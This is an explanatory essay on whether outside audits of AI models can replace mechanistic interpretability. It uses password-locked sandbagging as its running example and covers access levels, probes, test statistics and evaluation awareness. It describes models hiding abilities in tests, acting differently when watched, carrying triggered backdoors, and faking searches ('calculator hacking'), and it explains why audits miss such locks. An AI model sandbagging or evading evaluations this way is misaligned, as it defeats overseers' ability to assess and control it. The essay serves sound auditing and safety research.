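# Can outside scrutiny of AI systems replace understanding how they work?

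## What outside scrutiny and interpretability each offer

External scrutiny of an AI system is examination by people who neither built the system nor answer to its builder. They may test the system, read its code, search the data behind it or interview the builder's staff. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Either can give a regulator or a customer some reason to believe what an AI company says about its product. Scrutiny requires access, time and competent people. Interpretability requires a method for turning a model's internal numbers into an explanation, and researchers are still working on such methods.

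To compare them, suppose a company states that its new language model does not hide abilities in tests. This matters because companies increasingly use outside test results to judge whether a model is safe to release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). If the model does worse than it could on a test of cyberattack skill, the company may release it with too few safeguards. Performing below one's real ability in a test is called sandbagging.

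*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial version of the problem that is easier to think about. In password-locking, researchers train a model to perform like a weaker one unless its input contains a certain string of characters, which restores its full ability. An outsider who does not know the string, or that one exists, has to find the lock some other way.

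### What a neural network's weights are

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so someone who reads the source code can in principle find the line responsible for a fault. Language models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons", that pass information from one layer to the next. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers later refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

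Training produces a very long list of numbers. A model can pick up a rule about how to behave in tests without anyone having written it, and that rule would be stored somewhere in the list. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

Most interpretability methods start from a model's activations, the values its neurons take while it processes a particular input. Activations change with each input, while the model's weights stay the same.

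### What each thing a company opens could show

The source code covers training, testing and how the finished product handles a user's text. A reviewer could use it to check whether the training procedure rewarded low scores on certain questions, or whether the testing program called a different version of the model from the one on sale. The code also helps outsiders fine-tune the model, because it contains settings that developers often spend weeks or months finding, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). But a password lock would not appear in the model's code, because the lock is in the weights.

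If somebody built the lock on purpose, the clearest evidence would probably be in the training data, where test questions would be paired with wrong answers, and the same questions with the password would be paired with right answers. The outsider would have to find those pairs among a vast number of other examples. Finding none would not rule out a lock, since a model can acquire a habit that no single example contains. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up.

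Evaluation results bear most directly on the claim. With the full logs, outsiders could check whether the company ran the tests it reports and whether it left out embarrassing runs. They could also see what the company has already tested and aim their own tests at the gaps. But evaluation results are also the evidence that sandbagging makes unreliable, because a low score is equally consistent with a model that cannot do the task and one that can but does not.

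An outsider who has the weights can run the model as often as they like, record its activations, and fine-tune it on a few examples to see whether a missing ability returns. Taylor and colleagues separate two aims. Elicitation means recovering a model's true level of ability, whatever was suppressing it. Detection means finding out whether the model was sandbagging, without missing real cases or flagging models that were not sandbagging. A company that only wants to know how dangerous its model is may need only elicitation, but checking the claim that the model *does not hide* abilities requires detection, which is harder. Even with this access, the outsider cannot read the weights the way one reads code.

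These things are rarely available together. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects to that term because most of these releases leave out the training pipeline and the datasets. Someone who downloads such a model could try to remove the lock by fine-tuning but could not search the data for the lock's origin.

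### Levels of access

Outsiders seldom choose what they can see of an AI system, so researchers classify examinations by level of access. Casper and colleagues took three of their terms for these levels from software testing and added two of their own. The last column of the table below applies each level to the example claim.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Possible use against sandbagging |
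|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test questions, coaxing prompts, guesses at a trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or some activations | Checking whether the right answer came a close second to the wrong one |
| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model through a controlled interface, but cannot copy the weights | Nearly everything in the row below |
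| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients (how the output would shift with a small change in each number) and fine-tuning | Training the model to bring back a missing ability; interpretability methods |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, details of deployment, internal test results | Searching for the lock's origin; checking how the company ran its tests |

The first four rows describe different degrees of access to the model itself. Outside-the-box access is separate, since someone could have every document and still be unable to query the model. The de facto row is a form of structured access, which lets outsiders study a system under controlled conditions while the developer keeps possession of it. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms on the company's premises, modeled on nuclear inspections. They argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous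 audit, though this is still disputed.

The labels in the table don't have settled meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four main names but classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. It also classes access to the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before answering, as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues allow it under black-box. It lists training data as outside-the-box in one of its tables and as white-box in its glossary. These differences matter for the example claim because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to bring out a hidden ability, and readers can't tell from the term "white-box audit" whether the auditors could fine-tune the model.

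Besides access to the model, an examiner needs information about it and time to work on it, which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate dimensions. Companies allow anywhere from less than a week before release to more than twenty working days. An outsider who has the weights for three days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has two months to do it.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers mostly work with black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything inside the model. It also reports that no single actor has complete visibility, because outsiders and users often meet behaviour that never came up in controlled tests. One attempt to combine the two positions is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like that of its staff.

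### What interpretability does with the weights

Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. One route is reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers did this successfully with a small network that performed modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). They found that it used Fourier transforms, a method based on waves, which is not how a person would add. The other route is to start with a concept that people already have, such as deception, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it.

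A few terms recur in this work.

A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, though the field has no satisfactory formal definition. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many now think of a feature as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It must rebuild each set of activations using only a few candidate features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one concept that a person can recognise.

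A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build the simplest kind, researchers collect labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weighted sum *w·a + b*, where *a* is the list of activations. A high total counts as a sign of dishonesty. A successful probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

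In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction *v* to the activations while the model runs, replacing *a* with *a + αv*, and see how the output changes as they increase the strength *α*. Because steering is an intervention, it gives evidence about causes that a probe alone does not.

Newer methods give the activations to a second language model, which describes them in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods along with the older tools. It also distinguishes the field from "explainable AI", a broader family that includes methods working from inputs and outputs alone.

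An argument by Casper and colleagues about a different fault, flattery of the user's politics, also applies to the company's claim. If no classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political flattery than any number of chats that showed none. Similarly, if a model's activations held no trace of whether it was in a test or in ordinary use, it would lack evaluation awareness, the ability to tell the two apart, and could hardly behave worse in tests on purpose. But one probe that finds no trace doesn't show there is none, since a better probe might find it. A full mechanistic account would remove that doubt, because it would cover everything the network computes and not only the properties someone thought to look for.

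### Openness, scrutiny and understanding

In public discussion, people often use "transparency" to mean three different things. Openness means the company has made code, weights, data or results available for outsiders to examine. Scrutiny means someone competent has examined them. Understanding means someone can explain why the system behaves as it does.

Openness, scrutiny and understanding can each occur without the others. A company could publish its model's weights without anyone ever testing them for sandbagging. It could let one auditor examine everything under a confidentiality agreement, which is scrutiny with very little openness. Its own researchers might find the mechanism of a password lock and tell no one.

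Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* makes a related distinction between interpretability, which concerns how a system works, and transparency, which concerns how people designed, tested and governed it. The chapter also notes that a model can be a black box either because observers can't access its internals or because the internals are too complex for them to follow. Publishing the weights gives observers access but doesn't make the internals easier to understand.

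### Assurance, and the question to settle

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system or its maker, while trustworthiness is whether the system or maker deserves it. A reassuring audit report could raise trust in a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, and a sound model could go untrusted because its maker let no outsiders examine it. Brundage and colleagues aim for what they call well-calibrated trust. They hold that public transparency alone cannot produce it for the most advanced systems, since many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

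Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, so it is narrower than trust and depends heavily on how the claim is worded. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, within a set scope and by set criteria. The company's sentence is too loose for that. One could tighten it to say that on forty named tests, this version of the model scores at most five points below what it reaches after fine-tuning, which an outsider with the weights could check. One could instead claim that no input exists on which the model recognises a test and underperforms. This second claim covers inputs that nobody has tried, and it is much closer to what the public would take the original sentence to mean.

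Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and list what each would miss. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with black-box access and accept much of what the company says; they would miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would bring out. The second level takes months and adds a search for sandbagging, with some use of the model's internals. The third includes extensive interpretability research. So outside examiners can use interpretability tools, and strong scrutiny may well include them. The important difference is whether confidence comes from an account of the mechanism or from checks that would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

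The question is then for which claims, and against which kinds of flaw, scrutiny gives as much assurance as a mechanistic account would. A fault that appears only on a rare input is harder to find than an accidental one that appears in one answer out of ten, and a lock built to get past reviewers is harder still. A model with evaluation awareness may behave differently because it is being tested. The answer also depends on whether the mechanistic account is complete, as Sharkey and colleagues define it, or partial, like those that probes and sparse autoencoders supply today. Scrutiny could fall well short of a complete account while matching a partial one.

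## Arguments over whether trust requires understanding

Philosophers of science have also asked whether trusting a computer simulation requires understanding it. A climate simulation performs far more calculations than any person could follow, yet scientists believe its results. Either they are wrong to believe them, or people can be justified in trusting a process whose steps they do not understand.

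### Trusting a process for its record

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend the scientists. They start from the idea that a process is epistemically opaque to a person who cannot obtain and check all the steps that would justify its result. Having the steps is not enough, since someone with a complete printout of a simulation's calculations might not live long enough to check one percent of it.

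Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a researcher is justified in believing a result *p* if it comes from a reliable simulation *m*. Goldman does not require the believer to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they name four places to look for them:

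- *Verification* checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and *validation* compares the results with measurements of the world.
- *Robustness analysis* compares differently built models to see whether they agree.
- A history of successes and failures shows how similar methods have done before.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though only weakly by itself, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

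Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms generally, but it applies less well to language models. An outsider can check a climate program against the equations it is supposed to solve. Nobody has written down the function that a language model is supposed to compute, so an outsider can verify the training code but not the weights. Trust in the model therefore has to rest mostly on validation and its past record.

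*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) raises two further difficulties. People who judge a system usually have only a few signs of its reliability, and they may give those signs too much weight. Rare failures can also be serious. A diagnostic system that tells one cancer patient they are healthy still counts as reliable if it is right nearly all the time. Likewise, a model that hid one ability in a thousand would have an excellent record, even if the tests were meant to find that ability.

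### Is running the model enough?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Shen treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs. A "trust contract" defines what a user trusts the system to do, using a distribution of inputs, some tasks that measure *f*'s behaviour on them, and a rule *S* that turns the measurements into success (1) or failure (0). The system's trustworthiness is the probability *P(S = 1 | B)*, where *B* is all the user's evidence about how *f* behaves.

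On this argument, anyone who can run *f* on any input can gather evidence about any contract, so they do not need an explanation of *f* as well. In complex cases, an explanation would not be enough by itself either. Software engineers test even programs they have read closely, and some questions about how some programs behave can only be answered by running them.

The claim that running the model is sufficient is close to true by definition, but Shen concedes that in practice it can take enormous effort. How much effort depends largely on the contract. Users who can sample the inputs they care about can estimate performance directly, while others have to infer it from other inputs. A claim about forty named tests is easy to check directly. A claim that *no* input exists on which the model recognises a test and underperforms is much harder to check, because one such input refutes it and there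 is no natural distribution to sample from.

Shen also relies on models being deterministic, meaning that the same input and random seed always give the same output. This doesn't help with evaluation awareness, because a prompt that looks like a test and a prompt from a customer are different inputs, and a deterministic function can treat them differently.

Shen sees a use for interpretability, mainly in finding weaknesses. One analysis found that an image classifier relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict, without testing new photographs, that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon. Shen considers evidence that a model has learned the right things less useful than trying the model out. Shen mostly sets aside cases where a company runs the system and the user has to trust the company too, though external scrutiny is largely meant for those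 cases.

### Drugs and other black boxes

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount how the philosopher Alex John London uses these cases to argue that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing a transparent system over an opaque one that diagnoses more accurately puts patients at risk.

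Explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison refutes the case for banning opaque systems altogether. But they argue that accuracy in a validation study does not guarantee better health, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the output. Doctors may ignore or avoid a system they can't interpret.

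The comparison with drug trials has a different weakness that matters more for hidden abilities. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in a research hospital as in a kitchen cupboard, so trial results carry over as long as the patients are similar. A language model's behaviour, however, depends on its input, which may contain signs of a test. A password-locked model would look equally weak however often researchers repeated the trial without the password.

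Developers can adapt as well. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The people a system judges can also adapt. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton describes how borrowers improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Medicine has some of this problem too, since bacteria evolved resistance to penicillin and the drug's early record would now be misleading. London's comparison works best for systems like a classifier of retinal photographs, which has a narrow range of inputs and which nobody is trying to fool.

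Since other people are black boxes too, Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, propose treating AI systems much as we treat each other. We can ask a system for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and bring up what it said earlier. People often invent reasons for their actions afterwards, so this kind of questioning has never depended on accurate self-reports. But Chater and Myers admit that humans share a cognitive architecture and a history that AI systems lack, and that a capable system might stay consistent while deceiving its questioner.

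### What a record leaves out

Goldman's espresso machine supports a prediction about tomorrow because tomorrow will be much like today. Durán and Formanek build this condition into their account, which holds that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a *similar* one. But deciding which situations are similar requires some idea of what the process depends on. Someone who knows nothing about espresso machines can't tell whether the hardness of the water matters more than the colour of the cup.

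Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. More tests on records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that the model was accurate. A doctor who could read what the model had learned about asthma could have spotted the danger beforehand.

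A defender of testing can answer that the hospital should test the model on the job it will do, allocating care. That seems right, but such a trial might reveal the fault only by harming asthma patients.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that people can read in the first place. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts used to predict whether someone would be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, so if people enter 1% of them incorrectly, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

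Rudin's argument is strongest for data of this kind, with a modest number of meaningful variables. Nobody knows how to write a capable language model as a short list of rules. Rudin also has little faith in the usual alternative, a second model that explains the opaque one. The explanation can't match the original everywhere, or it would make the original unnecessary. It may also reproduce the outputs while getting the reasons wrong. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS used only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

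This objection applies less to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers study the model's own activations and can intervene on them. But a sparse autoencoder is itself a second model, and it reconstructs the activations imperfectly. So Rudin's argument for understanding does not automatically extend to the partial understanding that researchers can get of language models today. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. An explanation could be good enough for that and still be too imprecise to show that a model has no hidden behaviour.

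### The dispute over black-box audits

Auditors have had their own version of this argument. Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits, and Cathy O'Neil (2024) answered them one by one in *Black Box Auditing Is Fine*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, had hoped to learn what more she could do with better access, but she was not impressed.

One limit of auditing is that a model has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors rely on rules of thumb about which ones to test. O'Neil replies that she uses real cases rather than made-up inputs. She collects all the historical data she can get, sometimes through a regulator that demands it, and looks at how the system treated actual people. This also gets around evaluation awareness, because a system that made its decisions before anyone planned an audit can't have been behaving well for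 the auditor's benefit. The company could still hand over a flattering selection of the data, though. The method also requires historical data, which a model awaiting release doesn't have, and a password that nobody has typed yet won't appear in the logs.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. O'Neil doesn't mind how the system reasons as long as it consistently passes, preferably on a battery of tests. But the pneumonia model would have passed consistently until a hospital started acting on it, and its reasoning was the best available clue that it would then start failing.

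On the other points O'Neil largely accepts the facts but denies that they matter. Black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately or explain its decisions reliably, and they learn little about how to repair it. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense anyway. In her view an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, for example whether a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly, and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who also did the repairs would have a reason to look for faults that are easy to fix.

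O'Neil and Casper's group both seem right, because they mostly have different claims in mind. O'Neil checks whether a system in use is harming identifiable groups of people. For example, patients' records are much better evidence than a model's activations of whether a hospital's algorithm treats black and white patients alike. Casper and colleagues also worry about hidden dispositions, such as backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off), deception, and abilities that return after a little fine-tuning. If a company claims that its model does not hide abilities, O'Neil's method gives her no injured group to look for.

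Much of what Casper and colleagues want from deeper access is also stronger tests rather than understanding. An auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, which is far more efficient than guessing. In what they call a latent space attack, the auditor alters the model's activations directly, because some failures are easier to provoke that way than through text. An auditor could do both, and fine-tune the model too, without being able to explain how it works.

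Casper and colleagues make one argument for understanding itself. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box, and statistics can make this limit more precise. Queries can reveal failures, but a thorough account of the model's computations could give evidence that failures are absent across broad classes of input. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet scaled such an account to large models.

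### Why published weights are unlike published source code

People who want AI companies to publish their models often appeal to open-source software, where strangers read the code and report its faults. The comparison is fair for a company's training code but not for a model's weights. Programmers make source code readable by naming things, dividing the program into functions and adding comments, so a stranger can find a bug in one file without understanding the rest. The weights that training produces have no such names or comments to guide a reader.

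Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than two thousand years, and the reader would still not know whether the model had a password lock. Length is only part of the problem. Large programs are also too long for one person to check, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. But volunteers can divide up a long program because each part makes some sense separately. Chater and Myers observe that what a modern network does is spread across vast stretches of it rather than contained in one readable module, so people who each read a share of the weights would have no findings to combine.

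Outsiders can learn from published weights only by running tests on the model or applying interpretability methods to it. Both are much easier with the weights, so publication still helps. But the number of people who have downloaded a model is a poor guide to how many have examined it.

### Why interpretability findings need outside checks

Outsiders may therefore need interpretability for what they cannot test, but interpretability findings also need outside checks. If the company reports that its researchers trained a probe and found no sign that the model recognises tests, that is still the company's claim about its own product. An outsider would want to know what examples the researchers trained the probe on, whether it works on a model that does recognise tests, and how many other probes they tried before reporting this one.

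Durán and Pozzi describe a regress that arises when people trust an algorithm because a second program explains it. People then need a reason to trust the second program, and if a third program explains the second, they need a reason to trust the third. The explanation might also serve the interests of whoever supplies it. Durán and Pozzi see two ways to end the regress. People can find an explaining program simple enough for humans to check, or they can take one on faith.

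Experiments offer another way to check an account of a model's mechanism. A correct account lets people predict what the model will do on untried inputs and how its behaviour will change if they suppress a particular feature. Outsiders can test those predictions by running the model, without needing a further explanation. Shen's claim that running the model is necessary looks strongest here, since even a complete mechanistic account would need this kind of check.

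Interpretability researchers have asked for something similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent calls for the field to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce, and its open problems include when mechanistic understanding is necessary. The research frontiers described in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) include techniques that beat black-box methods at finding and fixing flaws. A company that has invested in interpretability has a stake in that comparison, so it should not be the only judge. Outsiders could plant a flaw in a model and see whether the company's interpretability team finds it without being told what it is.

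## What a clean test record can prove

If a language model passes all 10,000 tests that outsiders run on it, its true failure rate could be zero or just low enough for the tests to produce no failures.

### The rule of three

Call the failure rate *p*. The model passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

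(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

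For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people use the model ten million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Many public test sets are much smaller. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, and Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a perfect score on it only bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 174.

Kaur still thinks a clean record is good evidence about common failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 about once in 200 attempts. But a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass them all 95% of the time, so its perfect score would hardly distinguish it from a model that never fails.

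### Failures that one input in a billion sets off

A failure locked behind a password is much rarer. Suppose that one random input in a billion triggers some harmful behaviour. Then 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it. An outsider would need three billion clean tests to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a billion. At ten million uses a day, ordinary users would trigger the behaviour about once every hundred days, and someone who knew the password could trigger it at any time.

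Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* warned that the dependability people require of such software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

Testers can learn more from each test than whether the model passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer when sent repeatedly. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of queries, which allowed extrapolation from a small set to a large one. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method depends on near misses, and a password lock might produce none, since a model that receives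 a nearly correct password may behave exactly as if it had received no password.

Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling prompts at random. Kaur describes a red-teaming campaign, an organised attempt to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With random prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

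These percentages are invented. A real tester would have to measure them by running the campaign on models known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a test. Testers can also easily overcount trials, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the last reply, has run only one trial.

### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on inputs like the ones in the tests. Applying this bound to customers' use assumes that their inputs resemble the test inputs. Without that assumption, as Kaur points out, a clean record puts no upper bound on failures in use, because every failure could occur on inputs that the tests leave out.

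Building tests from real use is one way to make the assumption more believable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. The misbehaviour rates in these tests were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The one bad miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times more often than forecast.

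Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs. When the researchers used a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still informative. Either source can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would be unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

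Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests differ from real use in some way, such as their format or the tools they offer the model.
2. The model can detect the difference, as current models often can.
3. The model's behaviour can therefore depend on whether it is in a test.
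4. A model that is safe everywhere and a model that is safe only in tests may then behave identically in every test.
5. A clean record is equally likely from either model, so it gives no reason to believe in one over the other.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help tell the two models apart. Both are equally likely to pass each test, so each clean result multiplies the odds between them by 1, and the odds are the same after ten million clean tests as after ten.

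This holds strictly only if the model recognises every test. Suppose it mistakes a random 1% of them for real use. Then 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence about real use as 100 would, and the upper bound on failures in use rises from 0.03% to 3%, or 300,000 a day. More tests would add some assurance, but the testers couldn't say how much without knowing how many tests the model had failed to recognise.

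Tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, even though it may underperform on purpose or, as O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, act more cooperatively in a test than it would in use. A model can't fake success at a hard task, so if it writes a working cyberattack in a test, it has that ability.

Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove models' ability to tell tests from real use, by training them so that a probe could no longer read from their activations whether they were in a test. This reduced misbehaviour that depended on the setting. In one type of model, which wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, the misbehaviour stopped even though the probe could still read the signal, so a tester could not conclude that the model had lost the ability to behave differently in real use.

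### How much more reviewers add

If a company lets many outsiders examine its model, the benefit depends partly on whether they all miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. The chance that ten reviewers all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Now suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, while each reviewer's average chance of finding a flaw is still 0.2. Each reviewer must then find a visible flaw with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Ten reviewers together miss all of the invisible flaws and about 3% of the visible ones, or 32% of all flaws (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71¹⁰).

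| Reviewers who look | Flaws missed if reviewers are independent | Flaws missed if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% |
| 20 | 1% | 30% |

The two columns are the same when nobody looks, because every flaw remains, however many people had permission to look. They are also the same with one reviewer, so measuring how often a single reviewer finds flaws can't show which column is closer to the truth. Testing that requires several people to search for the same known flaws.

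Real flaws won't divide neatly into visible and invisible, but reviewers often miss the same ones because they have the same access and tools. Ten people who can only send prompts to a model will probably all miss a long password. A different kind of reviewer then helps more than additional reviewers of the same kind. Going from ten reviewers to twenty only lowers the share of flaws missed from 32% to 30%. Replacing one of the ten with someone whose methods catch half of all flaws, including invisible ones, lowers it to 17%.

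Test prompts can overlap in the same way. Kaur notes that benchmark designers write many prompts as variations on a few templates, so a model that passes one variation will probably pass the others. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of tests shrinks by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 10,000 clean tests then provide only as much evidence as about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,000.

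### Proving what a model does from its mechanism

An inspector can disprove the company's claim by finding a password lock in the model's weights. If they find none, they have ruled one out only in the part of the computation they can explain. Even if that part is 99%, a lock could be in the other 1%. To show that the model contains no harmful mechanism, they would have to explain everything it computes.

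Checking a neural network's parts one at a time can't rule out deception. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to use networks' weights to predict their behavior, points out that no single neuron can be deceptive. Deception would come from interactions among many neurons. Cryptographic theory also shows that some planted flaws can escape both testing and inspection of the weights.

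For very small networks, researchers have turned an explanation of the mechanism into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one layer and was trained only to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that all the networks worked in much the same way. A network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

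Such a network has about 17 million possible inputs, so one can prove its accuracy by trying them all. This takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. Gross and colleagues used part of their explanation to reduce the number of cases. With about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, they could guarantee an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation were shorter still, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%.

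The guarantees weaken because researchers have to assume the worst in a proof about anything they can't explain. The unexplained parts of these networks looked like small random errors, which did little harm in practice. But without knowing how the errors combine, the researchers must allow for each one making the next worse. In some proofs, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy almost to zero.

Even the 95.3% guarantee would not rule out a password lock. It allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and a lock could be triggered by just one of them. Trying every input would find the lock, but that is impossible for a language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proofs of such guarantees still work only on small models.

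ARC is pursuing an easier goal than proof. It wants to estimate from a network's weights how often the network fails, using less computation than running it on random inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a success with a network of only 10 weights that identifies the smaller of two numbers. A few calculations on the weights gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of random tests to establish. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has so far not succeeded with one of 432 weights, and would consider even matching random testing on that network a major breakthrough.

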